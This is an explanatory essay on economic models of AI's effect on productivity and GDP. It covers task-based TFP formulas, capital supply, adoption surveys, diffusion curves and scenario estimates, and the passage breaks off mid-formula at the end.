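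Recent estimates that use the task approach are mostly well above Acemoglu's. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts his figure with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, based on records of how people use its model Claude. People bring Claude the work it does well, so those records could overstate the saving on an average exposed task. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate up to 0.9 points.

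### From code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues also measured what happened to the extra code, including the combined effects of the three generations of tools on each stage of software production.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
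| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on the study quotes an economist who keeps hearing that developers can do a day's work in minutes. That may be true of writing code, but people still have to review the changes, decide what to build and prepare it for release. Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck in code review inside firms.

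Demirer and colleagues estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. Suppose code and human review each account for half the cost of a release, and the amount of review stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. With an elasticity of 1, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 67 percent.

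The theorem can account for much of this gap between code and releases if the modeller applies the saving to the right costs. If writing code makes up 30 percent of the cost of a release, and AI cuts that part by 64 percent, the release becomes 19 percent cheaper and the same budget pays for 24 percent more releases. Applying the 64 percent to a programmer's whole salary would overstate the saving. Modellers are more likely to make this mistake when they use exposure estimates that count entire jobs, or trials that measure only the stage where AI helps most.

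The 30 percent gain in releases happens to be close to the 27 percent saving that Acemoglu assumed based on early trials of support and writing. Reaching that gain took three generations of better tools, and gains in other exposed work could be smaller because software is the most advanced use of AI. This makes his third input look more reasonable than his second. However, releases are an imperfect measure because one can contain far more than another, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

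Demirer and colleagues also have some evidence on new products. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared much faster in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. But total use of newly launched apps didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces they studied, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have discovered them yet. So far, then, leaving out new consumer apps has made little difference to Acemoglu's estimate. The critics have a stronger case with products like new medicines, which take years to reach patients.

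### Where the theorem stops working

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. In the example of the $100 product, suppose the $10 task becomes 90 percent cheaper instead of 10 percent. If the firm can't change its mix of inputs, it saves $9. If it can easily substitute the cheaper task for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, it saves $47. The formula works well for savings of 27 percent on a few percent of GDP, but not for a technology that does half of all work almost for free.

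The theorem also requires efficient markets. If some businesses are inefficiently small, cheaper inputs that lead them to expand can be worth far more than the direct saving, as the railroad estimates showed.

New goods are a harder problem, because the theorem weights every improvement by existing sales. Insulin had no sales in 1920, so its invention would have had no value under the formula. Adding up savings on today's tasks will always miss the gains from new goods, however good the data.

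The theorem gives only the change in TFP, so modellers have to estimate separately how much further GDP rises when firms respond to AI by investing more.

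## From productivity to GDP: capital and other inputs

In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent but GDP by about 8 percent, mostly because firms add capital. Rearranging the TFP formula, with the usual income shares of 40 percent for capital and 60 percent for labour, shows how much the extra capital contributes:

GDP gain ≈ TFP gain + (0.4 × rise in capital) + (0.6 × rise in labour)

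If TFP rises by 3.2 percent and the economy has no more capital or labour than before, GDP also rises by 3.2 percent. If firms add 13.5 percent to the capital stock, GDP gains another 5.4 percentage points, for a total of 8.6 percent. With 17.2 percent more capital, the total is 10.1 percent. The same estimate of AI's effect on productivity can therefore lead to GDP estimates that differ by a factor of three, depending on how much capital economists assume firms will add.

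*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives an extreme example in which machines become able to do every task in the economy. The gain in output depends on how much capital the economy has relative to labour. With equal amounts of each, full automation only doubles output. With ten times as much capital as labour, output rises elevenfold if the two were poor substitutes beforehand.

### Tasks, workers and machines

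In Korinek and colleagues' model, the economy combines many tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. It can augment workers, so that they do a task faster, or automate the task, so that computers do it without them. Either way, the cost of the task falls by the same percentage. Automation may also lead to new tasks for people, and the reinstatement ratio is the number of new tasks per automated task.

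Without AI, GDP grows by 2 percent a year. Using $100 of capital for a year costs $11.50, of which $5 covers wear and obsolescence and $6.50 is the owner's net return. This 11.5 percent is the rental rate. When AI makes firms want more capital, the rental rate rises, and investors supply more according to

percentage rise in capital = ε × percentage rise in the rental rate

where ε is the elasticity of capital supply. At ε = 0, the capital stock stays on its no-AI path whatever firms are willing to pay. At ε = ∞, investors supply any amount at the old return. Korinek and colleagues use 3. Their labour force, by contrast, doesn't respond to AI at all, whereas in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's railroad model most of the effect came from people moving to America.

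The first-order equations, which are accurate for small changes, are

Δr ≈ [mda + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ)a) × ψmd ÷ s_K] ÷ (ε + σ ÷ s_L)

Δy ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K ÷ s_L)Δr

Here Δr and Δy are the changes in the logarithms of the rental rate and of output per worker, compared with the no-AI path. For small changes these are close to percentages. The other symbols, with their values in the middle scenario, are:

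- m = 0.30, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay
- d = 0.40, adoption, the fraction of that work people actually do with AI
- a = 0.45, the fall in the logarithm of cost, equivalent to a 36 percent saving
- ψ = 0.75, the share of AI use that is automation
- ρ = 0.25, the reinstatement ratio
- σ = 0.5, the elasticity of substitution across tasks
- s_K = 0.4 and s_L = 0.6, the capital and labour shares

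### The middle scenario by hand

AI does or helps with 12 percent of the economy's work (md) and automates 9 percent of the economy's work (ψmd). The product mda is 0.054, so the TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent, as in the task formula.

The square bracket in the first equation is the extra capital that firms would want at the old rental rate:

0.054 + (0.75 − 0.225) × 0.09 ÷ 0.4 = 0.172

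So they want about 17 percent more capital. Investors supply that much only if ε is infinite. With ε = 3, the rental rate rises by 0.172 ÷ 3.83 = 0.045, and capital by three times as much, 13.5 percent. Output per worker then rises by

0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.0203 − 0.0150 = 0.086

The first term is the gain if capital grows only as fast as output. The second is the effect of moving work from people to machines, after allowing for new tasks. The third is negative because tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so as automated work gets cheaper, more spending goes to the work that people still do. The last term is the loss from capital becoming more expensive.

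| Elasticity of capital supply | Rental rate, first-order | Capital, first-order | Output per worker, first-order | GDP, the paper's exact result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +20.7% | 0 | +3.2% | not reported |
| 1 | +9.4% | +9.4% | +7.0% | +6.4% |
| 3 | +4.5% | +13.5% | +8.6% | +8.3% |
| 6 | +2.5% | +15.1% | +9.3% | +9.1% |
| ∞ | 0 | +17.2% | +10.1% | +10.0% |

The first-order figures are log changes multiplied by 100, so 8.6 corresponds to a gain of 9.0 percent. Most of the gap between that and the exact 8.3 percent comes from unemployment, which the two first-order equations leave out. With everyone in work, the exact equations give 8.9 percent. At an elasticity of zero they give about 2.4 percent, less than the first-order 3.2, because the machines for the automated tasks then have to come from other work. The approximation is much worse for large changes. In the most extreme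 scenario, it would give a GDP gain of 41 percent instead of 32.

Most of the extra GDP comes from letting capital respond at all. Raising the elasticity of capital supply from 0 to 1 adds almost 4 points, while raising it from 3 to infinity adds less than 2. The elasticity matters more for wages. In the exact results, the average wage is 1.6 percent below its no-AI path at an elasticity of 1, and 5.6 percent above it at infinity. When capital is scarce, its owners collect the gain as higher rent, which can outweigh what workers gain from higher productivity.

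### Why automation calls for more capital

Suppose a firm pays a worker $1 to do a task, and AI cuts the cost by 36 percent. If the firm automates the task, it pays 64 cents to rent machines instead. At a rental rate of 11.5 percent, 64 cents rents about $5.50 of capital. The worker is free to produce something else, so the economy gets the machines' output as well as the worker's. If AI only helps the worker, the firm saves the same 36 cents, but the worker still does the task. The economy then needs only enough extra capital to support its higher output.

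In the equations, the first-order TFP gain is 3.2 percent whether AI automates all of the work it affects or none of it.

| Use of AI | Extra capital wanted at the old rental rate | Output per worker, elasticity of 0 | Output per worker, elasticity of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All augmentation | 5.4% | +3.2% | +4.9% |
| Three-quarters automation | 17.2% | +3.2% | +8.6% |
| All automation | 21.2% | +3.2% | +9.9% |

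A common rule of thumb for estimating the GDP gain is to divide the TFP gain by the labour share, assuming capital grows in line with output. This gives 3.2 ÷ 0.6 = 5.4 percent, the same as the model's result for pure augmentation with an infinite elasticity. The rule leaves out the shift of work to machines, which the middle scenario includes. That scenario's ratio of GDP gain to TFP gain, 2.7, is therefore too high for someone who expects AI to work mostly as an assistant.

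### The three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work done with AI | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, against the no-AI path | 0 | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
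| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, gives GDP in three scenarios as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. The extreme scenario assumes that AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it, that 90 percent of its use is automation, and that it creates no new tasks for people. In that scenario, GDP is a third larger than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher.

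Unemployment rises because displaced office workers have to find other kinds of jobs, and because cognitive wages fall too slowly for employers to keep everyone. This lowers GDP, but in the middle scenario it affects GDP much less than capital does over a few years. Faster research adds little in any scenario, raising the stock of ideas by at most 0.6 percent by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back. Several economists who reviewed the model thought it might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

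Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share of income hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the 60 percent used in the model. Using 53 percent in the first-order equations lowers the middle scenario's output gain only from 8.6 to 8.4 percent, because a larger weight on capital partly offsets the smaller TFP gain.

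### How much investment an elasticity of 3 requires

The value of 3 is half the elasticity of about 6 implied by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), a study of automation and inequality. In their model, a rise of one percentage point in the net return raises the capital stock by about 50 percent in the long run, but the economy takes decades to adjust. Moll and colleagues note that much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues concede that even 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the capital that automates office work is computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

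Their own figures imply a very large increase in investment. The model's capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 13.8 percent more capital is worth 48 percent of a year's GDP, or about $16 trillion. The first-order equations put capital only about 1.6 percent above its no-AI path in mid-2026. Adding the rest in three and a half years would require extra net investment of about 12 percent of GDP a year, or around $4 trillion. By comparison, all US private fixed investment is about $5.5 trillion a year.

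*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest AI investors spent $381 billion on capital in 2025 and expect to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this spending will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of US GDP, up from 0.6 percent in 2022. These totals include spending outside the United States and on things other than AI.

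The $16 trillion probably overstates the capital AI itself would need, because the model has only one kind of capital, which loses 5 percent of its value a year. Servers wear out or become obsolete much faster, so each dollar of servers has to earn more rent, and firms need fewer dollars of them to do a given amount of work. If servers lose 25 percent of their value a year, their rental rate is 31.5 percent, and replacing $1 of wages takes $2 of equipment instead of $5.50. Even if all the extra capital were of this kind, firms would need to spend roughly $2.2 trillion a year more on it, including replacements, which is twice the 2027 estimate for the five companies.

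If investment instead runs 3 percent of GDP above its no-AI path from mid-2026 to 2030, capital would end up about 4.4 percent above its no-AI path, and GDP would be up by 3.2 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 5.0 percent. The 3 percent figure is roughly the rise in the five companies' spending between 2022 and 2027, and using it assumes that none of this spending displaces other investment. If all the investment went into servers that lose a quarter of their value each year, the GDP gain would be about 6 percent. So with the same assumptions about what AI can do, a GDP gain of 5 or 6 percent by 2030 looks easier to defend than one of 8 percent.

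The extreme scenario requires far more capital. Its capital stock is 56 percent above the no-AI path, a difference equal to almost two years of GDP.

### Can finance keep up?

So far, companies have raised money for AI easily. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Axios, that AI-related borrowing has increased other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion. This supports Korinek and colleagues' argument about global finance. But the boom is still much smaller than the one in their middle scenario, and the supply of money could become less elastic as the sums grow.

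One reason is that people who expect to be much richer have less incentive to save. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link growth to the return that savers demand, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially. In the standard theory of saving, with Moll and colleagues' value for people's reluctance to postpone spending, savers demand a return 2 percentage points higher when consumption grows one point faster. In the middle scenario, GDP growth rises by more than 3 points but the net return rises by only half a point. Foreign savers could provide some of the missing capital, but many of them would also expect AI to make them richer.

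Risk could also make capital more expensive. Wachter and Wachter first assume that global investors supply capital elastically at a fixed return. They then calculate the return investors would require in an economy with such uncertain growth, and find that the premium for holding shares instead of safe assets rises by about 3 percentage points.

The elasticity also applies to the whole capital stock, so a fall in other investment offsets some of the gain from extra servers. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, quotes an analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics who calls the decline in investment outside AI "worryingly broad-based". Goldman Sachs's small estimate for crowding out suggests that AI caused little of this decline by raising borrowing costs.

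### Chips, power and builders

More investment spending doesn't help if the inputs it would buy are unavailable. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by about 4 percent. The average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level, though some of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive kinds of memory. Taken at face value, the figures imply a one-year supply elasticity of about 0.03.

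That is not an estimate of ε, which measures how the stock of all capital responds to its rental price over several years. Memory is one component of that stock, and manufacturers can build more factories. But Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, reports that the chipmaker Micron has already committed most of next year's supply. If Micron is right that the shortage will worsen through 2028, it would last through most of the period in which the scenarios' capital has to arrive.

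Shortages have also reached finished equipment. Makers of AI servers have raised prices by up to 45 percent months after customers signed contracts, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026). A company that pays 45 percent more gets 31 percent fewer servers for the same money, so spending forecasts overstate how much capacity it will add. The model leaves this out because it holds the price of a new machine constant. In the earlier example, a 45 percent increase would raise machine rental from 64 cents to 93 cents and almost eliminate the saving from automation.

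The lack of price pressure in 2025 was weak evidence that supply was elastic. FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices* shows that US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 19 percent between January and May 2026, after years of little change. It suggests that companies pay for land, buildings and cooling first, and only later find out which chips they can't get.

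Construction workers are scarce too. Axios reports that gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on projects outside technology, which draws workers and equipment away from other building. The evidence of an electricity shortage is thinner. The investment firm Westwood describes energy as a major bottleneck and says that developers are turning to on-site power, which may cause further delays. TD Economics, the research department of a Canadian bank, points out that a shortage of any one input can delay a project that is already financed. A finished data centre waiting for a power connection counts as capital in the national accounts even though it isn't operating yet.

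The best counterargument is that better software lets each chip do more work. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. Soto and colleagues show that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing power has fallen steeply for years, although they see memory becoming a binding constraint. If a year of progress lets the same server do three times as much work, a 45 percent price rise hardly matters for that work. But companies might use the efficiency to run larger models or attempt harder tasks, and then they would still need more servers.

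An elasticity of 3 by 2030 therefore seems too high for the capital stock as a whole, though not absurd for AI equipment once the current shortages end. The results at an elasticity of 1 are a better central case, but even they require 9.3 percent more capital, more than current spending plans would provide.

### Why income rises less than GDP

GDP is a gross measure, so it counts the production of a new server but doesn't subtract the value that existing servers lose. In the middle scenario, the extra capital is worth 48 percent of no-AI GDP and depreciates by 5 percent a year, which equals 2.4 percent of no-AI GDP. Maintaining the capital stock therefore takes 2.4 percentage points of the 8.3 percent gain. If foreigners own some of the extra capital, they receive the net return on their share, which is 7 percent in this scenario.

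| Gain in 2030, as a share of no-AI GDP | All US-owned | Half foreign-owned | All foreign-owned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| After depreciation | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After depreciation and payments to foreign owners | 5.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

These columns are simple arithmetic on the paper's figures. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance but don't specify how much, and their model doesn't calculate national income. If the extra capital were all servers that lose 25 percent of their value a year, depreciation would subtract 4.4 points instead of 2.4, and the gain would be 3.9 percent even with no foreign owners.

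Global finance makes a large GDP gain more plausible but a large gain in American income less plausible. If Americans finance the investment themselves, they keep the returns but consume less while they build. In the middle scenario, the required investment of 12 percent of GDP a year exceeds the whole GDP gain, even in 2030, so Americans would have to consume less than they would have without AI or borrow from abroad. American companies also own data centres in other countries, whose profits would add to US income but not to US GDP.

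## How adoption assumptions change the result

Korinek and colleagues assume in their middle scenario that, by the start of 2030, people will use AI for 40 percent of the work it could affect. The results of both first-order equations are proportional to that share, so halving it to 20 percent would reduce the gain in output per worker from 8.6 percent to 4.3 percent. Published figures for AI adoption run from about 2 percent to almost 90 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

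### What the surveys count

AI may be able to do a task but cost more than it is worth. A firm may also use AI while its staff still do most of the suitable work without it. So there are four separate shares: the share of work AI could do, the share of work where using it would be worth the cost, the share of firms that use it at all, and the share of work people actually do with it. Estimating AI's current effect on GDP requires the last one.

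The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that work AI could automate accounts for 40 percent of US labour income. It assumes that 23 percent of this work will be worth automating, a figure from computer vision that Acemoglu also used. Together, these figures imply that AI will automate just under 10 percent of the economy.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is measured and who is sampled. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys for late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, a survey of workers found that 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich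 (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that this figure covers only businesses in the records of one company, Ramp. He also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Measure | Date | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations that regularly use AI (McKinsey, worldwide) | mid-2026 | almost 90% |
| US workforce at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
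| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | September 2026 | 56% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | early October 2026 | 25% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

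The last two rows come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the Census figure for October comes from a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Firm size accounts for much of the spread in adoption estimates. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from the Census data that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23 percent of the smallest firms. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census adoption figure for last winter from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

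The wording of the question matters too. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent. (In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau write "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The rate went from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, so this seems to have mattered much less.)

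### Why 18 percent of firms isn't 18 percent of the work

Eighteen percent of firms use AI. A modeller could use that figure as the share of exposed work done with AI if adopting firms had an average amount of exposed work and used AI for all of it, and nobody at other firms used AI. But Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who ran the Census Bureau's detailed AI survey, find that 57 percent of adopters use it in no more than three business functions. If adopters do a quarter of their exposed work with AI and the other conditions hold, the share falls to 4.5 percent. Weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate to 32 percent and the share of exposed work done with AI to 8 percent.

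Workers' own answers give a higher figure. If the 6.3 percent of work hours spent using AI all fall within Penn Wharton's exposed 40 percent, people already use AI for about 16 percent of exposed work. This is close to 18 percent only by coincidence, because light use within adopting firms lowers the share, while the greater weight of large firms and employees' use of chatbots on their own initiative raise it.

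Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they did with AI. For two-fifths of tasks, more than 20 percent of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share is below 70 percent for every task. Exposure accounts for 5 to 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on how it is measured. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills.

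The survey of workers also gives a rough check on the size of the saving. Respondents estimated how much longer their work would have taken without AI. In total, work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken about 8.5 hours without it. That is a saving of 26 percent, almost the same as the 27 percent that Acemoglu took from early trials. The close match is only weak evidence, because the responses were guesses, in brackets as coarse as "more than four hours".

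### The logistic curve

New technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. Economists often describe this S-shape with a logistic curve:

adoption in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − h)))

The ceiling is the share at which adoption levels off, h is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. Adoption grows fastest in year h, by ceiling × k ÷ 4 a year.

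Suppose full adoption would raise GDP by 6 percent, and the gain is proportional to adoption. Adoption starts at 1 percent of its ceiling and reaches 99 percent after 5, 10 or 20 years.

| Years to reach the ceiling | GDP gain at year 5 | GDP gain at year 10 | GDP gain at year 20 | Peak growth effect, points a year | Growth effect in the tenth year, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
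| 10 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The assumed speed of adoption changes the estimated GDP effect elevenfold at year 5 but hardly at all at year 20, so it matters much more for a scenario about 2030 than for one about 2050.

In every case, the growth effect disappears once everyone has adopted the technology. GDP stays 6 percent higher, but there are no new adopters to raise it further. Projecting the peak growth effect of 2.5 percentage points over ten years would give a gain of 28 percent, almost five times the true one. For growth to stay higher, the adoption ceiling or the gain per user has to keep rising, for instance because AI keeps improving.

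The ceiling on adoption is hard to estimate from early data. The Census rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Logistic curves with ceilings of 40 percent and 100 percent of firms can both pass through these two points. Both curves give about 21 percent for April 2026, when the survey found 19.8 percent. For October 2030, the curve with the lower ceiling gives 39 percent and the other gives 71 percent.

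### The OECD's scenarios

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. For labour productivity their range is 0.4 to 0.9 points. They adapt the task formula to individual industries:

productivity gain = gain on a task × exposed share of tasks × adoption rate

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) set the gain on a task at 30 percent. In slides presenting the paper, they put adoption after ten years at 23 percent in the low scenario and 40 percent in the high one. They based these rates on how electricity, computers and the internet spread among American firms. The high scenario also assumes that extra software lets AI help with more tasks. An industry with 50 percent exposure and 23 percent adoption gains 3.5 percent over the decade, and one with 80 percent exposure and 40 percent adoption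 gains 9.6 percent. The higher adoption rate alone multiplies the result by 1.7, while the top of the TFP range is 2.4 times the bottom.

The OECD team then adds up the gains across industries with a model in which industries buy from one another, so savings in one also lower costs in others. If demand for the services that AI makes cheaper hardly grows, industries that improve slowly take up more of GDP and the total gain shrinks. Filippucci and colleagues find in their 2026 update that this loss is small if customers switch readily enough, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

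The weak point is the adoption rate. It measures the share of firms that use AI, but the formula assumes those firms use AI for all their exposed work. The OECD economists try to count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, but even these firms may do most of their exposed work without it. The Census rate passed 23 percent in August 2026, which makes the low scenario look too low, but that rate is based on a newer, broader question. On the old question, which is closer to the OECD's definition, the rate was just under 10 percent in September 2025.

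Results also differ between countries. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues base their slow adoption scenario on electricity, their medium one on computers and the internet, and their fast one on mobile phones. By 2034, adoption reaches between 30 and about 60 percent in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and between 15 and 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. This adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The gain also depends on each country's mix of industries. The five industries most exposed to AI, which include finance and professional services, produce about a quarter of US output but only around 15 percent in Germany, Italy and Japan, so Germany could gain less than the United States even if it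 adopted AI as fast.

### Why Penn Wharton's boost peaks in 2032

The Penn Wharton Budget Model multiplies the long-run gain from the task formula by an adoption rate that rises over time, following a timeline based on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. It projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost then falls to around 0.1 by the end of the 2030s, because firms will already have adopted AI for most of the work where it is profitable.

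A permanent boost of just under 0.04 percentage points a year remains because the industries most exposed to AI already had faster productivity growth, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy. TFP ends up 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

Faster adoption would make the peak earlier and higher, but it would hardly change the figure for 2075. With today's inputs and a labour share of 0.6, the task formula gives about 1.4 percent even when adoption is complete. Most of the later gain comes from assuming that the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10 to 15 percent and the average labour saving from 25 to 40 percent. These changes raise the result to 3.6 percent.

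Penn Wharton reports the same percentages for GDP as for TFP, so its GDP figures leave out extra capital. Dividing the TFP gain by the labour share, a rule of thumb for including that capital, would raise the GDP gain in 2035 from 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

Penn Wharton's timeline now looks slow. People already use AI for 6.3 percent of work hours, about two-thirds of the share of the economy that Penn Wharton expects to be worth automating with current technology. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saved 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later. If all the saved time became output, the 2.2 percent would raise TFP by about 1.3 percent, nearly the whole gain Penn Wharton expects by 2035.

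Much of the time saved with AI has probably not become output. Workers may overestimate the savings or spend them on longer breaks, and bottlenecks like code review can keep the rest from increasing output. Yotzov and colleagues find that nine in ten executives say AI has not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years.

### Paying first and gaining later

A firm may also have to reorganise before AI raises its output. Suppose it has 100 employees and produces 100. For a year it takes five of them off their usual work to clean up data, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. Output and measured productivity both fall by 5 percent. The firm has also invested in a better way of working, but national accounts often miss this kind of investment. The next year the five return to their jobs and output reaches 108. Measured productivity rises by almost 14 percent that year, although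 the true gain from the original level is 8 percent.

Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Early data understate the technology's effect while firms are reorganising, and later growth rates overstate it. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. They also say that nobody can directly observe what it costs a firm to connect AI to its systems, so it is hard to know how deep the dip should be.

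Asia Business Daily (2026) reports some direct evidence of a dip. According to the economist McElheran, productivity at firms that use AI heavily falls by about 1.3 percent at first, and revenue, employment and productivity improve later. If such firms produced a fifth of GDP and all went through the dip together, measured GDP would be about 0.26 percent lower, which could offset a gain of the same size elsewhere in the economy.

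The J-curve can also be used to explain away any disappointing figure. The executives, most of whom report no effect so far, expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is as consistent with ordinary optimism as with a J-curve. If the J-curve explanation is right, heavy AI users should overtake similar firms within a few years, and productivity should grow faster in highly exposed industries than in the rest. Soto and colleagues don't yet see such a divergence in the industry data.

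### Is AI spreading faster than computers did?

Penn Wharton reports that major technologies have spread through workplaces at much the same pace, reaching 40 to 50 percent of workers by the end of their first decade. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 39 percent of workers used generative AI in a given week. By this measure, it is spreading two to three times as fast.

Chatbots are easier to adopt than electric power or computers were, partly because users need little new equipment. A factory that switched to electric power had to buy motors and wiring, and a company that wanted computers had to put one on each desk. A chatbot runs on the laptop or phone a worker already has, and the expensive machines are in someone else's data centre. A firm can begin with a monthly subscription, and employees can use a chatbot without asking permission.

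This argument is convincing for first use but much weaker for deep use. Soto and colleagues point out that going from isolated tasks to whole workflows requires reliable and often costly integration with a firm's own systems, which a subscription doesn't cover. Executives who use AI regularly are still light users on average, and the average across all the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed is only 1.5 hours a week. But Bick and colleagues find that experienced users turn to AI for more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as people learn.

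Hours of use are a better guide than the number of users to whether a scenario for 2030 is realistic. The share of hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in a little under two years. At the start of 2030, it will be about 11 percent if it keeps rising by the same number of points a year, or about 15 percent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario assumes that people will do 12 percent of the economy's work with AI by then, which is quite achievable if an hour with AI means more than a quick question to a chatbot. Their extreme scenario requires 30 percent, about five times the current share, in three and a half years.

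## Very large effects and the work that is not automated

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, machines take over more than a quarter of the economy's work within a few years, and GDP is about a third higher as a result. Some people in the AI industry expect far more, with growth above 10 percent a year through the 2030s. Whether that is plausible depends largely on the work AI doesn't do, because making some work cheap adds less to GDP when other necessary work is still scarce.

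### If some work were free

Suppose AI makes a fifth of the economy's work free. The people and machines that did that fifth can now help with the rest. If everyone wants goods and services in fixed proportions, so that the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is close to zero, the remaining work gets 100 units of inputs instead of 80, and output rises by 25 percent.

With a higher elasticity, people also shift towards whatever the free work can produce. At σ = 0.5, the square root of the price level is the average of the square roots of all costs, weighted by initial spending. It falls from 1 to (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8. The price level is then 0.64, and the same income buys 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as much. For any share s of spending and any σ below 1, the formula is

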